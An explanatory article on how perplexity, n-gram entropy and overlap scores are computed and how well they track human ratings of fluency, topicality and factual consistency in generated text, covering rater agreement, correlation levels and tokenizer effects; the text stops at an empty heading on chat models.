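# Perplexity, n-gram entropy and overlap scores as stand-ins for human ratings of generated text

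## What the scores stand in for and how they are checked against people

Automatic evaluation of generated text assigns a score to a passage written by a language model and uses that score in place of a reader's opinion. Researchers who change a model, or change how it picks its next word, want to know whether the output still reads well, keeps to its subject and gets its facts right. Asking people is slow and expensive, so many papers report automatic scores instead. These scores measure how predictable a passage is, how much it repeats itself, or how many words it shares with a text that a person wrote.

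In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Over those years, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. According to the survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), most papers either included no human evaluation or included one but no test of whether the automatic scores correlated with it.

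### What readers judge

Here are three passages of 27 words each.

> The Paris passage: The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair, and millions of people visit it every year.

> The looping passage: The Eiffel Tower is a famous tower in Paris.

> The Rome passage: The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in Rome. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair, and millions of people visit it every year.

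Naturalness, or fluency, is how far a passage reads like competent human writing. The Paris and Rome passages are equally natural, but the looping passage is not natural. Topicality is how closely a passage stays on its assigned subject, and all three passages do. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, showed their raters a passage that fails on topicality because it praises Rome's restaurants and shopping and never discusses the tower. Factual consistency is agreement with a given source text or list of facts. If the list puts the tower in Paris, the looping passage is consistent with it and the Rome passage is not.

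Raters often have to guess what "fluency" means. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reviewed translation research and found that annotators had almost never received a proper definition. Existing definitions also differ in how they treat repetition. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences and rated the quality of the whole text separately, as coherence. Under that definition, the looping passage could get full marks for fluency because each of its sentences is fine. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) counts freedom from repetition as part of fluency, so the same passage fails under its definition. Anyone who compares a repetition score with fluency ratings needs to know which definition the raters had in mind.

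Factual consistency means agreement with a source, which may itself be wrong. If a travel leaflet puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a passage that repeats the error is consistent but false, while a passage that puts the tower in Paris is true but inconsistent. Researchers create this situation on purpose in model editing, when they overwrite a fact inside a model. The word "hallucination" has been used for both problems. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning grew from text without grounds in the input to text that is wrong about the world. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for keeping the two apart, with "factuality" for established world knowledge and "hallucination" for conflict with the user's input or the training data. A rater checking consistency only has to compare the text with its source, whereas a rater checking truth has to know the facts or look them up.

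### Scores with and without a reference text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these add up to 1. After "The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in", a model might give "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.002 (invented figures). To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. A model can also assign probabilities to the tokens in any existing text, and perplexity combines those probabilities into one number for the whole passage.

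Perplexity of this kind requires a fixed reference model to supply the probabilities, but no reference text. N-gram entropy measures how evenly a passage spreads its short word sequences, and requires only the passage. It is the same for the Paris and Rome passages, because swapping one word that occurs once for another leaves every count unchanged. Overlap scores such as ROUGE, TF-IDF similarity and BERTScore measure how closely the passage resembles a reference text, usually one that a person wrote.

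Human judgments divide in a similar way. Raters can judge naturalness from the passage alone, but they also need the prompt to judge topicality and a source to judge factual consistency. Some scores are therefore more plausible stand-ins for a given quality than others, even before any testing. Papers seldom state which quality a score stands in for, though. Yang and colleagues found general-purpose metrics used as broad proxies for quality, with no further detail.

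### How people record a judgment

Most studies use a point scale. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) gave each rater 810 texts and a description of each point from 1 to 5. A 1 is largely unintelligible, a 3 is clear but has some errors or awkward constructions, and a 5 "reads as if written by a proficient native speaker". Rosati and colleagues instead asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed with statements, for example that the passages were "natural sounding text close to what a human would write".

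Ratings also depend on what raters see and when they see it. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), six students first rated fluency without seeing the reference text, then rated how much of the reference's meaning the output conveyed. The guidelines in *LingGen* (2024) instruct raters to ignore factual correctness when they judge fluency, so the Paris and Rome passages should get the same fluency rating.

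When raters compare passages, they don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. In a pairwise (A/B) test, the rater picks the better of two passages. In a ranking, the rater orders more than two. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) describes a study in which people ranked the outputs of five systems at a time, with ties allowed, and the researchers broke the rankings into pairs to build an overall order.

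Raters can also use labels to judge factual consistency. They read a passage and a claim, then mark whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. For example, a passage that says only that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome contradicts the claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but is neutral toward a claim about the tower's height.

### Agreement between raters

If two people rate the same passages and their answers have little in common, an average of those answers is a poor target for any score. The obvious check, the share of cases where they agree, misleads when one answer dominates. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that. It compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce from the same stock of answers, $D_e$:

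$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Negative values mean systematic disagreement, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. When two raters each give every passage one of two labels, $D_o$ in the *RedactionBench* (2026) definition is the share of passages on which the raters differ, and $D_e$ is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would differ. With $a$ ratings of one kind and $b$ of the other, $D_e = 2ab/((a+b)(a+b-1))$.

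Suppose two raters check ten passages for contradictions. They agree that eight have none, and on each of the other two only one rater sees a contradiction. Their raw agreement is 80%, though they never agree that a passage contains a contradiction. $D_o$ is 2/10 = 0.20 and, with 18 ratings of one kind and 2 of the other, $D_e$ is 72/380 ≈ 0.19, so alpha is about −0.06. If they had agreed on four clean passages and four contradictory ones and split on the other two, raw agreement would still be 80%, but alpha would be 0.62.

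On a point scale, Krippendorff's alpha can weight each disagreement by its size, commonly the squared distance between the two ratings, so a 2 against a 6 counts far more than a 4 against a 5. It also works with any number of raters and with missing answers, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes, and this is a large part of its appeal.

Agreement between raters tends to be low for generated text. Rosati and colleagues report values of 0.21 for naturalness, 0.21 for factual consistency and 0.09 for topicality on their seven-point statements, compared with about 0.65 on the supports/contradicts/neutral task. The labels may well be easier to apply, but Rosati and colleagues did the labelling themselves while student volunteers filled in the survey, so the task alone may not explain the gap. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which only 18% of 135 generation papers included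 any analysis of agreement.

### Correlation, across passages and across systems

With ratings in hand, researchers ask whether the score rises and falls with them. Three coefficients do most of the work, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the relationship is to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

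Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same idea to ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ counts the pairs of items that the two measures put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$). Without ties it equals $(C-D)/(C+D)$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that the measures agree on three pairs in four. The variant $\tau_b$ adjusts for ties, which are common in ratings. For example, three raters on a five-point scale can produce only 13 different averages.

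The choice of correlation coefficient can change how closely a score appears to match human ratings. If four passages have ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.82. The sign of the correlation also depends on the score. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so if perplexity followed fluency closely, it would correlate negatively with fluency ratings.

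A bigger choice is whether to correlate passages or systems, where a system is a model together with its sampling settings. Passage-level correlation compares the score and the ratings on single passages. System-level correlation first averages the score and the ratings over everything each system wrote, then compares the averages. In the invented table below, three systems each write three passages, all on different subjects.

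| | Human ratings (mean) | Score A (mean) | Score B (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3, 5, 7 (5) | 6, 3, 6 (5) | 1, 3, 5 (3) |
| System Y | 2, 4, 6 (4) | 3, 6, 3 (4) | 2, 4, 6 (4) |
| System Z | 1, 3, 5 (3) | 4, 1, 4 (3) | 3, 5, 7 (5) |
| Pearson, system means | | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pearson, all nine passages | | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Pearson, within each system | | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Score A ranks the systems correctly because its errors cancel when each system's scores are averaged, but it is useless for telling one system's good passages from its bad ones. Score B ranks each system's passages perfectly but puts the systems in reverse order, because it scores all of Z's passages too high and all of X's too low. Averaging doesn't remove these errors because they affect all of a system's passages in the same way.

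Both patterns occur in real data. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 metrics with human ratings on 30 datasets. The correlation for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, averaged 0.53 across systems and −0.02 within a system, much like Score A. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) reports a problem like Score B's in XCOMET, a machine translation metric with a high passage-level correlation of 0.65. The system that people ranked last of fifteen came twelfth by XCOMET score. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst.

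A reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the level at which it was computed, and even "passage-level" is ambiguous. Gao and colleagues distinguish pooling all passages, comparing different systems' answers to the same prompt, and comparing one system's answers to different prompts. Papers also mix correlation coefficients. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 for style-strength metrics across eight systems, but only 0.33 to 0.42 across 640 sentences. The system figures are Pearson's $r$ and the sentence figures are a version of Kendall's $\tau$, which is usually lower on the same data, so part of the gap comes from the change of coefficient.

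Filtering out bad passages one by one requires passage-level agreement with human ratings. System-level agreement is enough for choosing between two sampling settings, provided it holds for systems that are close together, where it is weakest. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only pairs of systems with small differences in score, the kind that papers usually report, and found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgment dropped to near zero. A high system-level correlation may come mostly from telling very good systems from very bad ones, which people rarely need a metric to do.

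### Why disagreement caps the correlation

Suppose a perfect score existed, one that matched the true quality of every passage. Its correlation with human ratings would still fall short of 1, because the ratings contain error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works this out for essay marking, and the algebra carries over. Write a rating as $Y = T + \varepsilon$, true quality plus a random error unrelated to it. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_Y^2$. Since the covariance of $T$ and $Y$ is just $\sigma_T^2$, the best correlation any score can expect is

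$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If one rater's answers have a reliability of 0.25, even a score that measures quality perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.5. Averaging three such raters raises this cap to 0.71, and averaging nine raises it to 0.87, because their independent errors partly cancel. Alpha is not quite the same as reliability, but the 0.21 for naturalness roughly implies a cap of about 0.46 against one rater and 0.72 against the mean of four. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore stronger than it seems when compared with 1.

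A metric can exceed the agreement between two humans without this indicating an error, although researchers often treat that agreement as the cap. Uto simulated 1,000 essays scored from 0 to 10 by very noisy markers. The two markers agreed with each other at only 0.48 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure related to alpha, but their average correlated at 0.80 with the true scores.

Noise in human ratings matters most when judging single passages. In the error-correction research that *Grammatical Error Correction* surveys, raters agreed at 0.9 to 0.99 about whole systems but at 0.3 to 0.6 about single sentences. Reliability also falls when nearly every passage reads well, however careful the raters are, because the spread of quality, $\sigma_T$, shrinks. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, fluency ratings average 0.92 when Gao and colleagues rescale them to run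 from 0 to 1. A low correlation with ratings like these is only weak evidence against a score.

These checks assume that raters err independently. If most raters miss the same fluently written falsehoods, their agreement (alpha) stays high, and a score that favors fluent prose will correlate well with their factuality ratings even though the text is false.

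## How perplexity under a reference model is computed

The reference model, which supplies the probabilities for perplexity, is usually different from the model that wrote the passage (the generator). The most common choice is GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

A program first splits the passage into tokens with the reference model's own tokenizer. It then runs the model over the passage, but the model writes nothing. At each position the program keeps only the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It takes the natural logarithm of each of these probabilities, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and a reference model $R$,

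$$\mathrm{PPL}_R(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln R(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ means all the tokens before the $i$-th. Here is the calculation for a passage of four tokens.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Third | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Average | | −1.498 |

The perplexity is $e^{1.498}$, or about 4.47. A model that spread its probability evenly over $k$ tokens at every position would give a perplexity of $k$, so 4.47 corresponds to a choice among about four and a half equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token in the passage has a probability of 1.

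Without the division by $N$, a long passage would nearly always score worse than a short one, because each added token lowers the total probability. But averaging also reduces the effect of a single error. Suppose, as before, that the model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.002. If the other probabilities stay the same, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" raises the perplexity of a 35-token passage by about 19%. In an article of 350 tokens, the same error raises it by less than 2%.

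The formula requires a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that perplexity is not well defined for masked models such as BERT, which fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides.

### How this differs from validation perplexity

Perplexity is better known as a score for language models. To compute validation perplexity, researchers compare how well different models predict a fixed set of human-written text that the models did not train on. To score generated text, they use one fixed model and compare how well it predicts different texts. People often confuse the two uses because the arithmetic is identical.

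Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which start from a fully corrupted sequence and revise many positions at once, call the second use generative perplexity. They rely on it because they generally can't compute the exact probability that such a model gives to a held-out text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write the two quantities side by side. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text, $G$ the distribution of the generator's passages, $R$ the model that supplies the probabilities and $L$ the length of a passage in tokens:

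$$\text{validation perplexity} = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)\right]\right)$$

$$\text{generative perplexity} = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\right]\right)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the passages are. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they match. In the first formula, $H(P)$ is the same for every model under test, so a lower value must mean that the model is closer to human text. In the second, $H(G)$ changes with the generator, so the generator's score can improve either because its text moved closer to what the reference model predicts or because it became less varied.

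The second formula does not use human text. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) show one consequence in *SOL*. They generated text with the four sizes of GPT-2 and scored all of it with GPT-2 Large. Perplexity was 12.5 for text from Small, 11.4 for Medium, 7.5 for Large and 8.5 for XL. The score favored the reference model's own text over text from XL, the most powerful of the four.

Generated text can have lower perplexity than human writing. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of models that rewrite AI text in a human style, the human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2. The outputs of two versions of BART came close, at 26.69 and 27.15, while those of Mistral-7B scored 9.03. The paper interprets Mistral's low score as a sign of over-smooth prose, but acknowledges that more formulaic grammar may explain part of it. Lower perplexity is better on validation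 data, but for generated text this rule stops applying somewhere around the perplexity of comparable human text.

Sampling settings affect the perplexity of a generator's output but not its validation perplexity, which is calculated without sampling. For example, lowering the temperature makes the generator pick its most likely tokens more often, which usually lowers the perplexity of its output.

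### Choices that change the number

Using the generator to score its own text is convenient but circular. The problem is worst when researchers have altered the generator, for example by steering, which means changing its internal activations to push its output toward a topic or style. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) always scored text with an outside model, OLMo2-13B, because they did not know how the methods under study had changed the generator's own probabilities.

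A reference model separate from the generator can still be too weak. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) replaced GPT-2 Large with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model more than ten times its size, after GPT-2 Large gave very good scores to repetitive samples. The paper argues that the reference model has to be considerably more capable than the generator for its probabilities to stand in for those of natural language. The language of the text also matters when choosing a reference model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) compared GPT-2 with mGPT, a multilingual model, and found that scores from a version of mGPT fine-tuned for the task agreed moderately better with human fluency ratings.

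Many passages respond to a prompt, and a program can handle that prompt in three ways. It can leave the prompt out and give the model only the passage. It can give the model both but average over the passage's tokens alone. Or it can average over the tokens of both, in which case the score partly measures the prompt writer's prose.

Scoring a passage with its prompt can give a very different perplexity from scoring it alone. Suppose the prompt is "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the answer is "In Paris." Given the question, "Paris" is almost certain to follow "In", but without it, thousands of other words could. A score computed with the prompt therefore depends partly on whether the passage suits the prompt, which is closer to topicality than to naturalness. Leaving the prompt out is better for a study of fluency alone, but it penalizes short answers that make sense only after their question.

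GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a program has to cut longer texts into pieces. If the pieces don't overlap, the first tokens of each piece have almost no context and get low probabilities. A sliding window with a stride of 512 instead moves forward 512 tokens at a time, and the program scores only the tokens it has not already scored. After the first window, each scored token has at least 512 tokens of context. When Hugging Face ran GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the perplexity was 19.44 without overlap and 16.44 with a stride of 512, a 15% drop.

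Length affects perplexity even when a passage fits into the window. The opening tokens are hard to predict, and they make up a larger share of a short passage. A system that writes three sentences can therefore score worse than one that writes three paragraphs, even if both write equally well.

The model has no context from which to predict the first token. Hugging Face's code leaves this token out of the average. Another option is to insert a start-of-text marker and score the first token given that marker. In the four-token example, leaving out the first token changes the perplexity from 4.47 to 4.31. In a passage of several hundred tokens, the choice makes very little difference.

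**The average over passages.** To score a system, a researcher has to combine many passages into one number. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of all tokens in all samples and exponentiates once at the end. One can also compute a perplexity for each passage and then take the mean or the median. Suppose three passages of equal length have perplexities of 10, 20 and 400:

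| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, then exponentiate | 43 |
| Mean of the three perplexities | 143 |
| Median of the three perplexities | 20 |

One garbled passage can dominate the mean perplexity of a set of passages but has little effect on the median. Pooling all the tokens and computing a single perplexity is less sensitive to such a passage than the mean and more sensitive than the median, but it gives long passages more weight. All three methods are valid. The median suits a researcher who wants to know how a typical passage reads, but it would hide the failures of a system that produces gibberish a third of the time.

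The final exponential matters less because it never changes which of two passages scores lower. It does stretch the distances between high values, so perplexity and average log-probability can have different Pearson correlations with the same ratings, though their Spearman correlations differ only in sign.

### Why scores from different reference models don't compare

Perplexities from different reference models can't be used to judge which of two passages reads better, because the models give different probabilities to the same text. Their tokenizers also affect the score, since perplexity is averaged per token and tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total natural-log probability, −90. The perplexity is $e^{90/30} \approx 20.1$ under the model whose tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens, but $e^{90/36} \approx 12.2$ under the one whose tokenizer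 splits it into 36. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

The generators can use any tokenizer. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) retokenizes all generated text with GPT-2's tokenizer before scoring it with GPT-2 Large, so every passage goes through the same procedure.

To compare models with different tokenizers, one can divide the total log-probability by a count that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of words or bytes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists perplexity per word, perplexity per byte, and bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the text's length in bytes. If the passage above is 160 bytes long, both models get 0.81 bits per byte.

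Bits per byte removes the effect of the token count, but the tokenizer still influences the result. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, such a model gets

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

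A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models get their lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte in this test. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie.

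Bits per byte is also a poor guide for choosing a reference model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. They found a correlation of 0.02 between a model's bits per byte on grammatical sentences and its accuracy at giving the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A fluency score depends on separating good sentences from bad ones, and a model that assigns high probability to good sentences is not necessarily better at this.

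The safest way to compare passages from two papers is therefore to score them again with one reference model and one set of choices.

### SLOR, a correction for rare words

Language models give rare words low probabilities even when the words fit the sentence. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) illustrates this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a model trained on text where "France" is far more common than "Tuvalu" will probably give the second a higher perplexity.

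They proposed scoring fluency with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which earlier researchers had used to model people's judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. It subtracts what one would expect from word frequency alone. For a sentence $S$ of $|S|$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\right), \qquad p_u(S) = \prod_{t \in S} p(t)$$

Here $p_M(S)$ is the sentence's probability under the language model, and $p(t)$ is a token's unigram probability, which ignores context. Higher scores indicate more fluent text, the reverse of perplexity.

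Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.02 and "Tuvalu" 0.0002 after "He is a citizen of", and their unigram probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.000001 (all invented). Each sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop. If the other six tokens have the same probabilities in both sentences, the Tuvalu sentence has 1.93 times the perplexity of the France sentence. Both have the same SLOR, because the model gives each country's name 200 times its unigram probability.

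In effect, SLOR measures how much the context helps to predict each word. A word that is no more likely in its context than its overall frequency suggests adds nothing to the score. A second "the" right after the first is much less likely than that, so it lowers the score.

The word-piece version, WPSLOR, applies the same formula to parts of words. A word-piece tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into more frequent parts. This let Kann and colleagues reduce the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to 16,000 and the training time from about five days to about twelve hours. The correction for rare words also matters less, since the parts of a rare word are more common than the word itself. GPT-2 also splits words into parts, so SLOR computed with GPT-2 resembles WPSLOR.

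In Kann and colleagues' own test, SLOR followed fluency ratings more closely than perplexity did, with correlations of 0.454 for words and 0.437 for word pieces. It requires token frequencies, ideally taken from the reference model's training data, as in their test. Using SLOR also means assuming that rare words don't make a text less fluent, which is reasonable for country names but less so for jargon in a text for the general public.

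### What recent papers use and claim

GPT-2 is still the usual reference model, although far stronger models are freely available. Franca and Tong name GPT-2 Large as the typical choice for diffusion language models. Keeping GPT-2 makes it possible to compare new results with old ones, provided that the other choices match. Macocco and colleagues describe perplexity as the de facto standard check on fluency in steering research, but dispute that it is reliable.

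Some papers state the link between perplexity and fluency as fact. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) says that perplexity "evaluates whether the generated puns are natural and fluent", a bold claim, since puns often depend on an unexpected word. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* calls GPT-2 Large an "external judge" and describes the method as a proxy for fluency and coherence. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* explains that a lower value means the text is more predictable under the reference model, then adds that this "empirically correlates with higher perceived fluency".

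Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026) include GPT-2 perplexity among the standard text metrics in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*. They note that researchers commonly use it for fluency and naturalness, but cite evidence that it is an unreliable sign of quality in many practical settings.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) builds the warning into its formula. Because repetitive text can have low perplexity, the paper combines perplexity with $\mathrm{Dist}_2$, a measure of how many of a passage's two-word sequences are distinct:

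$$\text{Fluency-Diversity Rate} = \frac{(\mathrm{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\mathrm{PPL})}$$

A varied passage with a $\mathrm{Dist}_2$ of 0.9 and a perplexity of 30 scores 0.24, while a repetitive one with a $\mathrm{Dist}_2$ of 0.5 scores 0.12, despite its much lower perplexity of 8. Diversity has most of the influence because the formula squares it but takes the logarithm of perplexity, so the result measures repetition as much as fluency.

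Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) describe perplexity the most cautiously. *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, their survey of ways to measure whether a message keeps its meaning in transmission, calls it a "weak proxy for fluency or grammatical naturalness" and recommends it only as a supporting measure. They say it can help detect garbled text when no reference is available, but a fluent sentence may still have the wrong meaning.

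## How closely perplexity follows human ratings of fluency

Published correlations between perplexity and fluency ratings range from about zero to 0.94. In most tests on single passages from older systems, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, while for text from chat models it is closer to 0.1. The correlation depends heavily on which texts the raters read. Positive values below mean that people gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity.

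### Single sentences from older systems

In 2018, Kann and colleagues tested perplexity on sentence compression, the task of shortening a sentence while keeping it readable. They used 2,955 compressions from four systems, and three to five people rated the fluency of each compression on a scale of 1 to 3. Their two reference models were LSTMs, the type of neural network used in most language models before transformers. Both were trained on news text, one on whole words and the other on word pieces.

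| Score | Human-written references | Pearson, words | Pearson, word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOR | None | 0.454 | 0.437 |
| Average log-probability | None | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| ROUGE-L | 3 to 5 | 0.429 | |
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.406 | |

Of the measures compared, perplexity correlates least with human fluency ratings, 0.07 to 0.08 below average log-probability. The whole gap arises because perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, and the exponential stretches high values, which distorts Pearson's $r$. Researchers who report Pearson correlations should therefore use the logarithm of perplexity.

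SLOR, which corrects for rare words, follows human ratings more closely than average log-probability does. The improvement is 0.051 with whole words but only 0.024 with word pieces, which probably do some of the correcting already. SLOR also did better than ROUGE-L, which compares the word order of a compression with that of human-written references. The margin is only 0.025 when ROUGE-L has several references, but SLOR needs none.

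The raters' agreement was 0.337 on weighted kappa. If that is roughly the reliability of one rater, even a score that measured fluency perfectly would correlate at only about 0.8 with the average of three to five raters. SLOR's correlation is a little more than half that.

A year later, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, found no significant correlation between perplexity and human ratings of naturalness. They studied three systems that rewrite negative Yelp reviews as positive ones and vice versa. Three crowdworkers rated the naturalness of 244 texts from each system, and the perplexities came from LSTMs trained on the original reviews. With 244 texts, a correlation of about 0.13 would have been statistically significant.

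Noisy ratings may be part of the reason. When raters scored texts one at a time, Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.17 or 0.31, depending on where the researchers divided natural from unnatural. It rose to 0.53 when raters chose the more natural of two texts. But even a reliability of 0.17 per rater would allow a correlation of up to about 0.6 with the average of three raters' scores, so noise can't explain the whole result.

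The texts varied in quality. One system turned a complaint about a building's management into "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management." Mir and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original reviews from machine output, and its choice of the more natural text matched people's 66% of the time.

Perplexity has followed human ratings more closely with GPT-2 as the reference model. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) compared ways to make GPT-2's output less toxic and less biased. Three annotators rated passages for fluency from 1 to 5, and the paper used GPT2-XL to compute perplexity. Across single passages, the correlation between perplexity and the fluency ratings was 0.41.

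That figure is hard to interpret because Yang, Yi and colleagues report one correlation without saying which passages it covers, and their two experiments had very different ranges of quality. Each experiment used 200 passages from each of three systems. In the experiment on bias, the average fluency ratings were 4.03 for plain GPT-2, 3.82 for the new method and 2.03 for a competing method that often produced ill-formed text. In the experiment on toxicity, the averages were 3.86, 3.77 and 3.71. If the correlation includes the competing method from the bias experiment, much of the 0.41 could come from the difference between that method's ill-formed text and the other passages.

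### Whole systems

Perplexity can appear to follow human ratings much more closely when researchers average it over whole systems. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* reports both sentence-level and system-level results for eight systems that rewrote 40 informal sentences as formal ones and 40 formal sentences as informal ones. Two proficient English speakers rated each rewrite from 0 to 100 on whether a native speaker could have written it in the target style. Perplexity was computed with two copies of GPT-2, one fine-tuned on formal sentences and the other on informal ones.

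Across systems, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 for formal rewrites and 0.65 for informal ones. Across single sentences, a version of Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.52 and 0.35, which means that perplexity and the raters put about 76% and 68% of pairs in the same order. Within each system, the results varied much more:

| System | Perplexity, formal rewrites | Correlation | Perplexity, informal rewrites | Correlation |
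|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26 | 0.33 | 24 | 0.02 |
| IBT | 26 | 0.32 | 33 | 0.17 |
| HIGH | 35 | 0.62 | 80 | 0.00 |
| NIU | 37 | 0.30 | 71 | 0.03 |
| RAO | 57 | 0.33 | 54 | 0.02 |
| LUO | 152 | 0.43 | 6,962 | 0.17 |
| YI | 182 | 0.31 | 205 | 0.27 |
| ZHOU | 218 | 0.36 | 103 | 0.42 |
| Human writers | 37 | 0.21 | 115 | 0.13 |

These are absolute Pearson correlations, so the small ones could even have the wrong sign. With only 40 sentences per system, a correlation below about 0.31 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

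This table makes the system-level correlation of 0.96 less impressive. Five systems have perplexities of 26 to 57 for formal rewrites, and the other three have 152 to 218, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between these two groups.

The correlation of 0.65 for informal rewrites is even weaker evidence. LUO's perplexity is more than thirty times that of any other system, so Pearson's $r$ depends almost entirely on how far LUO's average rating falls below the rest. There are also only eight systems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.93.

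The paper's explanation for the difference between the two directions is that a good formal sentence should be fluent, whereas a good informal one need not be, and people disagree more about informal sentences. The raters agreed slightly less on informal rewrites (0.63, against 0.70 for formal ones). Another problem may be that slang, odd spelling and missing punctuation are normal in informal writing but hard to predict. Even under a model fine-tuned on informal text, the human-written informal sentences had an average perplexity of 115, higher than the output of six of the eight systems.

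### Text from chat models

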